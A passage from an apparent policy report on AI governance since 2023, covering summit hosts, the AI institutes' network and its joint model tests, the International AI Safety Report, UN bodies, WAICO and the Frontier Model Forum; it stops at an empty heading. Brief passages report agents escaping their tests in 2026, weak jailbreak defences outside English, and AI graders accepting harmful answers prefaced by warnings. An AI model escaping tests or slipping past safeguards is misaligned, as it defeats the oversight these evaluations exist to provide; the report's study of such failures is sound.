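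This arrangement has kept the meetings going better than one might have expected. Knott observed in 2025 that the Paris statement did little to ensure a succession of summits, but a year later the next two hosts were known. Switzerland will host in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026). The arrangement is also cheap, and it has no secretariat that a finance ministry could close. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may cover some of this, though the government says they will have no influence on the agenda.

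The risk thresholds are the clearest example of a task that lapsed when the summits changed hosts. Ministers in Seoul wanted proposals before the French summit, but South Korea and Britain had no authority over France's agenda, and France had other priorities. Nobody had to report what had happened to the work or who had stopped it. Two and a half years after Seoul, the Paris Call still contained no common risk thresholds. The companies' frameworks fared better because the companies had to write them.

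A secretariat would not have made Vance or Macron want thresholds, but it could have put the unfinished item on the Paris agenda, so that governments would have had to reject it openly instead of letting it lapse. It would need a budget and a headquarters, which several countries would want to host, and governments would probably argue for years about who should belong. Summit hosts might also lose some of the freedom that makes the job attractive.

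The Swiss seem aware of the weakness and want partnerships and initiatives with "a lasting impact beyond the summit". Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who handles the subject, promised that the organisers would build on the results of all four earlier meetings (Schneider, in *From New Delhi to Geneva*). Outside groups have also pressed for lasting results. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* describes a workshop in which participants from five regions discussed which accountability mechanisms would make summit commitments meaningful. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) draws on a roundtable and 52 substantive written submissions about what the summit should deliver.

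The government chose Fabiola Gianotti to run the preparations. She headed the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025 and so knows how to get many governments to pay for one scientific project. ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026) reports that officials chose the plain name "Geneva AI Summit" for its neutrality. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities for the summit: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI.

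Safety is back on the summit agenda, but now with a focus on how AI is used. Governments at Bletchley Park worried about the models themselves, and the incidents of summer 2026 happened while developers and evaluators were testing models, before any customer was involved. Swiss officials say they have left the framework open enough to include new developments, and they have until June to add them.

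The gaps between summits have also grown. Less than seven months passed between Bletchley Park and Seoul, but 16 will pass between New Delhi and Geneva. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish alone keeps doubling in under five months, as AISI measured early in 2026, it will double at least three times between those two summits. Governments that want to move faster have looked for other forums. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that Britain, which started the series, now hopes to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. Like the summit series, the G20 has a rotating host and no permanent secretariat.

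## Who keeps the institutes' network and the scientific report going?

The network and the report depend mostly on Britain. Its AISI coordinates the international network of government AI institutes and houses most of the staff who organise the International AI Safety Report. The summits start again with each new host, whereas the network and the report have staff whose job is to carry the work over from year to year. Singapore has led as many of the network's joint tests as Britain, but no other government has as large a part in both projects.

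### From one institute to ten members

Other governments soon copied the British institute. By the Seoul summit in May 2024, the United States, Japan and Singapore had founded their own, and the European Union had set up its AI Office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to link such bodies. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists Germany and Italy among the signers, but when the Network began work that November, they took part only through the EU. Kenya, which is not on the list, was a member.

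The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list was the same in July 2026. India announced its own institute in January 2025 but is not a member.

The members have very different powers. The EU's AI Office is a regulator that has been able to fine developers and restrict their models since August 2026. The other nine mainly test models and do research. The members are also organised differently. For one joint test, Australia assembled a team from its national science agency, a university and three smaller organisations (Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025)).

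The institutes' sizes are harder to compare. The credits of the largest joint test, in 2025, give a rough idea. They list about 14 people from Australia, 12 from Singapore, 11 from Britain, four from Kenya and three from Japan. But they cover only one project, and a large institute may have sent only a few people.

The Biden administration hosted the Network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, and the US institute became its first chair. In a NIST fact sheet for the launch, officials announced more than $11 million from governments and foundations for research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud and sexual images of children. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years. The largest first-year contribution, $3.8 million, was to come through USAID, the US foreign aid agency. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025, so some of that money may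 never have reached researchers.

### What the joint tests found

The Network has published three joint tests. They were mainly meant to check whether institutes in different countries could measure the same thing in the same way, and the first showed that they could not yet do so reliably.

In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used public benchmarks (standard sets of questions) for school mathematics and reading comprehension. Both benchmarks were too easy to tell strong models apart, but that did not matter for a trial of method. On the mathematics questions, Singapore's first score was 89.9 percent and the American score was 96.4 percent. The teams then compared their code and traced the gap to how their software picked out the model's answers and how much room the model had to write out its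 reasoning, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent.

The gap was wider on the reading test, where Britain scored the model at 73.3 and the Americans scored it at 82.7. The American score was higher because they had let the model reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions, not because of faulty code. Both scores were correct, but a minister who saw only the lower one would have underestimated the model, and on a test of weapons knowledge that would be a serious mistake.

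Singapore led the second exercise, published in February 2025, with Japan as co-leader and Britain in charge of a separate cyber part. To find out whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. Defences against jailbreaks were the weakest. Privacy safeguards were an exception, as they were weaker in English than in several other languages.

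The institutes also used a third AI model to mark the answers, and then had people check its marking. The people and the model disagreed on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers, and on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages. They disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, which the marking model had accepted because of the warning.

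Some of the questions that worked in one legal system did not work in another. The Canadian team, which checked the Cantonese answers, noted that a question about infringing the copyright of *The Waste Land* tested nothing in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's copyright ran out in 2016. A team working only in English, in one country, would probably have missed the problem.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives a pass rate for safe behaviour of only about 40 percent in English. In the earlier test of ordinary conversation, the best results had reached about 99 percent. The models and topics differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the drop is large enough to suggest that models behave less safely when they can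 use tools. The AI markers did worse too. One disagreed with people on about 23 percent of cases and the other on about 28 percent, and in most languages they were too lenient.

Britain led the cyber part. AISI, the Australians and the EU's AI Office ran two open models through the same hacking tasks, changing one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process brought almost no extra successes. AISI warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and in its own work on frontier models, a higher limit does change the measured ability. Advice on how to test agents can therefore go out of date quickly as models improve.

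These exercises helped testers but were of little direct use in deciding whether a new model was safe to release. The institutes used public benchmarks and mostly tested models that anyone could download. Pre-deployment testing still depends on what each institute can arrange with the companies.

### Who runs the tests?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the published records of all three exercises to establish what each member did. Only Singapore and Britain led part of every exercise, which shows how much the network depends on them.

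| Joint test | Led all or part, and ran models | Also ran models | Took part, with no recorded model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Britain, Singapore, United States | None recorded | Not named |
| February 2025 | Britain, Japan, Singapore | Australia | Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, United States |
| July 2025 | Britain, Singapore | Australia, EU, France, South Korea | Canada, Japan, Kenya |

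The records are incomplete. The first exercise's report named only its three leaders, and some institutes may have done work that nobody recorded. But they do show that Kenya's staff wrote ten new tasks for the test of agents, covering fraud, phishing and impersonation and based on risks in their region. Singapore then ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. The automatic scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyans were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring tools.

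Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of an exercise. The Network's founders wanted instead to pool skills and avoid having ten institutes do the same work. Dividing the work is cheaper. Canada, a rich country with plenty of AI researchers, has not run a model in any of the exercises either, perhaps by choice. But the division becomes a problem if one of the leaders leaves, because some members have helped with joint tests without learning to run one.

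The risk that the exercises would stop without Britain has been shrinking. Three institutes ran models in the first exercise, four in the second and six in the third. Eight of the ten institutes have now run models at least once, so the Network could probably hold another exercise without Britain, though a smaller one.

### A new name and a year of guidance

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflected the members' long-term priorities and the speed of AI development. The British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from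 their own names earlier that year, so the Network's decision to do the same was unsurprising.

Britain became Network Coordinator at the same time. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, describes this as the institute's role "in 2026", which suggests that another member could take over next year.

The members' joint work changed along with the name. They published three joint tests from November 2024 to July 2025, but Adan and colleagues found none between then and October 2026. During that period, the members worked on written guidance instead. In February they announced eight points of agreement, for example that testers should say what a test is for, report how uncertain the results are and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. Few testers would object to any of these. The members also listed five questions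 they had not settled, including how much testers should publish about dangerous abilities.

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed *Best Practice* (2026), their first joint guidance. It covers automated tests of language models and is meant for outside evaluators as much as governments. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes its advice on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model, and finding bugs. The three teams in the 2024 pilot had run into almost all of these problems. The members also answered some of their open questions. The Canadian institute argued for publishing as much as possible while holding back details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. The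 French institute advised testers with little money to begin by asking what decision a result would change.

Guidance of this kind is easier to agree on than a joint test, and it probably reaches more people because any company or university can follow it. But the pilot was valuable because three competent teams had to compare their numbers and found that they didn't match, and writing guidance doesn't require that comparison. The members plan to turn to agents next. Another joint test would be more useful than another list of principles, because automatic marking worked poorly on agents in 2025 and the agents have improved a lot since.

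The Network does have some standing with governments. In the text published by the Dutch government, the Paris Declaration of November 2026 (also called the Paris Call) recognises the Network's role in making evaluation methods and results more comparable and easier for other countries to use. The United States, a member of the Network, did not sign it.

Membership also doesn't entitle an institute to another member's help. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI, so one member's government was blocking the work of the institute that coordinated the Network. Members share methods, but their founding statement doesn't oblige them to share models.

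### How the scientific report is made

The International AI Safety Report began as the "State of the Science" report promised at Bletchley Park, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. An interim version appeared in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

The field changes a lot in a year, so the team also issued two short updates in the autumn of 2025. The second, on technical safeguards and risk management, came out on 25 November (Australian government's *Second key update* (2025)). But when agents escaped their tests in July 2026, the ministers who had to respond were relying on a full edition written before those incidents.

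*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on the work of more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member of an advisory panel. The panel gives technical comments on drafts, and the writers decide what to do with them. People often compare the report with those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. That process is slow, but it makes it awkward for governments to disown the findings afterwards. Bengio's team can publish faster and more frankly, but a government that dislikes a finding can say it never agreed to it.

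No government formally endorses the report's conclusions, but a government that nominates a panel member supports the process. China, which does not belong to the Network, has nominated a member, as have India, Brazil, Nigeria and Indonesia. The United States had a member on the panel for the 2025 edition but not for 2026. That is a loss, because most of the leading AI companies are American and their government has less reason to pay attention to a report it did not help produce.

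The scientific report may not recommend policies, a rule that dates from Bletchley Park. The Australian government states that the 2026 edition follows this rule. The report can describe how well a safeguard works and how strong the evidence is, but it cannot recommend that a government require it. The rule also means nobody has to respond to the report, which is one reason the governments at the 2025 Paris summit could ignore it so easily.

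### What if Britain stopped?

Britain commissioned the report, and AISI houses the report's secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The UK government owns the 2026 edition, whose credits list nine secretariat staff at AISI and five at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. It is unclear how much Britain spends on the report. If the money comes out of AISI's budget, as seems likely, a minister could end this funding without closing anything or telling Parliament.

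The British state holds the copyright, but the report's text would remain available because its open licence lets anyone copy and adapt it. Canada would be the natural new host, since Mila already employs people who know how to produce an edition. Canada also belongs to the Network and signed the Paris Declaration. AISI's position inside a government, from which it can ask other governments for nominees and comments, would be harder to replace. There seems to be no agreed successor, and an interruption could easily mean that an edition is missed. Some governments might then turn to the UN's scientific panel, which already has a *Preliminary Report*, rather than wait.

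Bengio may be harder to replace than the secretariat. His scientific reputation is a large part of why governments and researchers take the report seriously. But he also campaigns on AI risk and signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so people who think such warnings are exaggerated have some reason to wonder whether he is a neutral chair. The team partly answers this concern, since its more than 100 contributors hold different views and would notice if he pushed the evidence in one direction. The team is also the best protection for the report if he leaves, because Clare, Prunkl and the other writers know the work, though a new chair would still need several years to earn the same trust.

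The Network seems less dependent on any one person or host. Its members meet cheaply, usually alongside a scientific conference that their experts would attend anyway, as they did in Vancouver and San Diego in 2025 and in Seoul in 2026. National leaders don't have to attend. Singapore has led part of every joint test and could take over as coordinator if Britain gave up the role.

Changes of government have already tested both projects. Sunak's ministers started the report and helped to found the Network. Both continued under Starmer, whose government hosted the report's secretariat for two full editions and began coordinating the Network. Burnham's government has since signed a declaration that relies on the Network, but it has not yet been in office for a full edition of the report. The next is due in early 2027 if the team keeps to its timetable.

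The change of administration in Washington was a harder test, because the Biden administration had launched and chaired the Network, and Trump reversed much of Biden's AI policy. The American institute did not take part in the 2025 joint test of agents. But American officials attended the directors' meeting that July, according to the Australian government, and the institute hosted the others in San Diego in December. The Network's 2026 guidance builds on an American draft. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute still listed the American institute as a technical partner, even though the White House had tried to keep new models from the AI Security Institute weeks earlier.

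The Americans have stayed partly because the Network is useful to them. In February 2026, NIST said its institute would use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement. This motive is less generous than the one the founders announced in San Francisco, but it may last longer. A government that wants other countries to test AI in its preferred way has a reason to keep attending, even if its president dislikes the word "safety". The report offers no such advantage, because its writers set no standards and take no instructions. The United States left the report's advisory panel while staying in the Network.

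## How have the G7, UN and industry bodies of 2023 fared?

Several of the bodies created in 2023 do not test models, so they need neither laboratories nor access to companies' systems. All of them still exist except a UN advisory body, which finished its work in 2024 and led to two larger bodies: a scientific panel and a forum for all 193 member states. China turned its diplomatic initiative into an international organisation, which is not yet fully operating. The G7's Hiroshima process and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, have changed less. None of these bodies can compel developers to do anything.

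### The G7's code and its questionnaire

The code of conduct that G7 leaders welcomed in October 2023 lists 11 actions for organisations developing advanced AI. Developers should look for risks before and after release, partly through outside testing, and publish what their systems can and cannot do. They should share information about incidents, guard their models against theft, and help people recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks. Other actions cover safety research, technical standards and personal data. A company could endorse the code without changing much, and at first nobody asked companies to show how they were following it.

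The G7 has no staff of its own, so it gave that task to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries with a permanent secretariat. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, in effect a long questionnaire based on the code. Answering is voluntary, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round that spring, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as several Japanese firms that do not build frontier models.

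Twenty reports could be enough, since only a few companies develop frontier AI. The answers are weak, though, because companies describe their own practices and no outsider audits them. A reader learns that a company tests for dangerous abilities but not how well. Still, the common format makes companies easier to compare, and an executive who has described a procedure in public will find it harder to drop quietly.

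The G7's leaders have meanwhile turned to other AI topics. Under Canada's presidency in 2025, their statement on AI focused on getting small businesses and public services to use it. Under the French presidency, officials updated the questionnaire in May 2026, alongside a meeting of digital ministers. When the leaders met at Évian a month later, they left the Hiroshima process out of their texts, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

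The leaders at Évian did pay attention to AI. They had a working lunch with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, discussed infrastructure, supply chains and how to share information about incidents, and called for AI systems suited to a child's age. OECD staff run the questionnaire, so it doesn't depend on the leaders' attention from one summit to the next.

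### The UN's long route to a scientific panel

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 39 experts to his High-level Advisory Body on AI. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue among governments, and a global fund to help poorer countries. Days later, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that included creating the panel and the dialogue.

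| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Guterres appoints the advisory body |
| September 2024 | The advisory body reports; UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact |
| August 2025 | The General Assembly creates the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| February 2026 | The Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members |
| 1 July 2026 | The panel publishes its preliminary report |
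| 6–7 July 2026 | The Dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva |
| May 2027 | The Dialogue is due to meet again, in New York |

All member states, including the United States, endorsed the August 2025 resolution creating the two bodies, according to UN Geneva (2025). Six months later, the United States voted against the panel's 40 proposed members, whom Guterres had chosen after an open call for candidates. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

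The vote shows one advantage of working through the Assembly, where every country has one vote and none has a veto. The United States could withhold its approval, which somewhat weakens the panel's standing in the country with most of the leading AI companies, but it could not stop the panel. The panel's members come from all five of the UN's regional groups.

The UN scientific panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel's first report covers seven areas, including health, farming, jobs, human rights, culture and security, a much wider range than the institutes' work on frontier AI. Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report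 on AI governance* (2026).

The panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. The panel also documented links between chatbots' tendency to flatter users and severe harm to mental health.

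Tanner and colleagues report that the chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Bengio's other report also makes no policy recommendations and covers many of the same risks, but the UN panel answers to every member state, including the many that nominate nobody to the other report's advisory panel. A government that distrusts a report with a British secretariat has less reason to dismiss one from a panel it helped to appoint.

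The panel also publishes short briefs between its annual reports. A brief on building countries' AI capacity, published on 22 November, highlighted the value of testing systems in a country's own languages to find where they fail. The institutes' joint tests had already suggested the same.

### What happened in Geneva

The Global Dialogue opened on 6 July 2026 with representatives of governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. In a speech published by the United Nations, Guterres said that the panel would supply the evidence and that the Dialogue "must now give the world direction". The delegates did not provide that direction. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) lists what participants wanted, including adaptable rules, a narrower digital divide and a move from abstract ethics to practical steps, but reports no binding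 decision.

During six months of preparations, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. This helps to explain why a forum of 193 countries struggles to take up the safety concerns raised at Bletchley Park.

The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Union called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

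Experts who discussed the meeting at a Brookings event two weeks later were mildly positive. Several thought the panel had moved the UN beyond capacity-building and into safety, and more than one saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI before, allAfrica (2026) reported. If he is right, the meeting included countries that the smaller clubs of 2023 could not, although attendance is only a first step.

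### Guterres's call for a framework

Guterres made his most ambitious proposal on 23 November 2026, at a special AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. He called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted member states to develop it within a year.

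Three days earlier, his own envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had lowered expectations by saying "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Gill described a framework that countries could use to build their own safety systems. That would be useful, since many countries cannot test a foreign model or respond to a serious cyberattack. Gill said rich countries have 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six in total. But voluntary guidance seems unlikely to provide independent oversight of companies in California or Hangzhou.

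The day after the summit, Guterres told the Security Council that AI companies must be accountable, and compared them with the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that those technologies earned trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account". His framework would hold AI companies to account less strictly. Aviation and nuclear regulators can ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor, but Gill had just ruled out regulation.

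Governments expressed sympathy but made few commitments. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, and the summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants wanted support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. She was probably referring to the call by Norway and Finland, which 32 countries and the European Commission had signed by then.

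Two leaders suggested putting conditions on companies' access to markets. Mottley agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of buying the technology. President Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before entering a market. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed it, so it had gained support since early November. Even countries without AI companies are customers, but it takes a larger market than Barbados, such as the European Union, to change a developer's behaviour.

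The largest powers had set out their positions two months earlier, when France brought AI to the Security Council. France's foreign minister wanted common rules under the UN. China called for shared governance, while the United States rejected international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, and that Russia's delegate said each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. The United States was still due to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, which suggests it prefers to observe the process as a participant.

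In the week of Guterres's call, a General Assembly committee approved a separate draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that the United States and the European Union had both objected. Russia wrote the draft, as Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026) confirms, and it is about access rather than safety, so the vote is a poor measure of support for Guterres's framework. But it does show how quickly agreement can break down, since the whole Assembly had backed the panel and the Dialogue a year earlier. The full Assembly takes up the Russian draft in December.

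Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to work towards the deadline Guterres set. The obvious place to negotiate a framework is the Dialogue's session in May, about halfway through the year he allowed.

### China's initiative becomes an organisation

Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative was a statement of principles, with no members and no office. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an organisation to pursue similar aims, and on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It will be headquartered in Shanghai, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Guterres attended the signing and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's initiative, as reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first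 global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

A council of members will make WAICO's decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. SESEC, a European office that follows standards policy in China, describes three priorities in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. WAICO is to build members' AI capacity, match countries that need technology with those that supply it, and support the UN's work. The founding agreement also mentions reducing risks and promoting safe and trustworthy AI. Safety is not one of the three priorities, although the 2023 initiative called for equal emphasis on development and security.

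Ten of WAICO's 29 original signers are African, including Kenya, South Africa and Ethiopia, and three more African countries joined soon afterwards. Kenya also belongs to the Network of AI institutes, so a country can belong to both. Some speakers at the Brookings event dismissed WAICO as mostly for show, with no Western members, few African ones and no clear commitments. They were wrong about African membership but had a stronger case on commitments. They thought Chinese companies had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing open models than Chinese diplomats had by making promises.

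SESEC asks whether WAICO will allow real variety or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards. The second outcome seems more likely, at least for technical matters, because most members have little AI industry of their own and China is both the host and the most capable supplier among them. This need not be bad for safety, because if China's government came to take the risks of frontier AI more seriously, it could use WAICO to spread safety requirements to dozens of countries.

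The organisation has not yet started work. In early November, China became the first of its 38 founding members to approve the founding agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Preparations for full operations were continuing.

### The companies' own forum

The Frontier Model Forum has grown modestly, with Amazon and Meta joining Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2024. The Forum and several philanthropists put more than $10 million into an AI Safety Fund for outside researchers, which is separate from the Forum's running costs. Although large for an academic laboratory, that sum is very small for these companies.

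The Forum mainly publishes technical guidance, for example on how to write a safety framework or test a model for dangerous biological knowledge. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new abilities. This may be the most valuable thing it does, because a company that discovers a new way to defeat safeguards can warn its competitors before attackers try it on them. Outsiders cannot judge how well this works, because the companies have good reason to keep such warnings private.

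Critics object that the Forum's members are overseeing themselves. The members decide what counts as good practice, choose what to publish and face no penalty from the Forum if they ignore its advice. The objection is right if anyone presents the Forum as oversight. It is weaker against the Forum's narrower work, because engineers at competing companies know things about attacks on their models that government testers would take longer to discover. Industry guidance becomes a problem when governments treat it as a reason not to write rules.

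That risk has grown. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that President Trump's September pact with company heads relies mainly on self-regulation. It also reports that executives linked to Anthropic and OpenAI have urged a slowdown in AI development, while the heads of Meta and Nvidia want to press ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all belong to the Forum. They can probably agree on how to run a biological test, but they are unlikely to agree on the most important decision, which is when a company should stop building a more powerful model.

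The experts at the Brookings event complained that outsiders see little of how laboratories manage risks internally, beyond the safety frameworks and the summaries that companies publish with each model. They suggested separating what companies should tell the public from what they should tell only evaluators and official bodies. The Forum already lets competitors share sensitive information privately. Extending this to independent evaluators would address part of the complaint without publishing anything useful to an attacker.

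### Handing work to a permanent body

The UN advisory body had no power and lasted about a year, but governments are still acting on its proposals because the General Assembly took them over. The Assembly meets every year and has staff who prepare its agenda, so delegates had to revisit the promise they made in the Global Digital Compact even if their leaders had lost interest. The OECD has played a similar role for the Hiroshima process. By contrast, no permanent body was responsible for the risk thresholds planned in Seoul, and they lapsed.

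The UN process has been slow. Guterres appointed his advisers in October 2023, and the scientific panel that they proposed published its first report 32 months later. Bengio's first report for the Bletchley Park countries took about six months. The UN panel spent only three of the 32 months writing its report. Almost all the rest went on consulting, negotiating the resolution and appointing the members. If agents' abilities double every four to seven months, as the panel found, they would have doubled at least four times in that period.

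Agreements among 193 countries also tend to be general. The August 2025 resolution passed unanimously partly because it created two bodies and left the content of any future rules for later. Proposals that cost money have moved even more slowly. The advisory body recommended a global fund for AI in 2024, and in November 2026 Guterres was still proposing one.

The two new UN bodies are not permanent either. The panel has a three-year remit, and the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, according to participants at the Brookings event. The Assembly, which is permanent, can renew both without American consent, but a majority of its members must support renewal. The Dialogue's mandate runs out first, after the meeting in New York in May.

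## Has political attention to AI risk faded since 2023?

By most measures, politicians pay more attention to AI than they did in 2023. National leaders' interest in its dangers fell in 2025, when the British and American governments prioritized growth, and rose steeply in the second half of 2026. Interest in the institutions that deal with those dangers has often changed independently of both.

These three kinds of attention are easy to confuse because one speech can contain all of them. A minister who opens a data centre is paying attention to AI, an MP who asks whether a company could lose control of a model is paying attention to AI's dangers, and a committee that asks why AISI did not receive the model is paying attention to the institution. In 2025 Starmer's government built its growth plans around AI but budgeted slightly less for AISI in the following years. A count of speeches that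 year would have shown rising interest in AI, but AISI did not benefit from it.

### Three accounts of how attention rises and falls

The American economist Anthony Downs described the issue-attention cycle in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay on the sudden rise of public interest in the environment and whether it would last. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and worries specialists, but the public hardly notices. Dramatic events then bring "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", when people are frightened but confident that society can solve the problem if it tries. In the third stage, they realise what a solution would require, including sacrifices by groups that benefit from the present arrangement. Interest then gradually declines as some people lose heart, others feel threatened by the remedy, and many get bored, usually while a newer problem is causing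 alarm. In the final, post-problem stage, the subject gets little attention apart from occasional revivals.

Downs thought that agencies governments set up while public interest is high often outlive that interest and continue to have some effect, which gives some hope for the bodies created in 2023. He thought an issue was most likely to go through the cycle if most people did not suffer from it directly, if it came from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not exciting enough to hold an audience. Frontier AI met the first two conditions in 2023. It is doubtful that it met the third, because the possibility of human extinction can hold people's interest.

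John Kingdon, an American political scientist, focused more on officials than on the public. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that three things usually develop separately: officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and elections or the national mood change what politicians are willing to do. When the three coincide, a "policy window" opens and advocates can present their existing proposal as the answer. The window often closes soon, for example because the people in office change. In 2023, the problem was ChatGPT and the warnings that followed it, the proposal was outside testing, and Sunak and Biden were willing to act. If Kingdon is right, official interest in safety should have dropped when they left office, whatever the public thought.

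In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, which he called focusing events. Such events are sudden and fairly rare, they cause harm or suggest that worse harm could come, and they are concentrated on a particular place or group. Officials and the public learn of them at about the same time. Nothing that led to the institutions created in 2023 fits that description well. On Birkland's account, political attention should have jumped only when something visibly went wrong, and more so if organised groups were ready to use the event.

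Downs's cycle implies that political attention to AI risk would decline gradually after 2023, once the costs of action became clear. Kingdon's account implies a drop when governments changed in 2024 and 2025, and Birkland's implies a jump after the first serious incident.

### What the legislative records show

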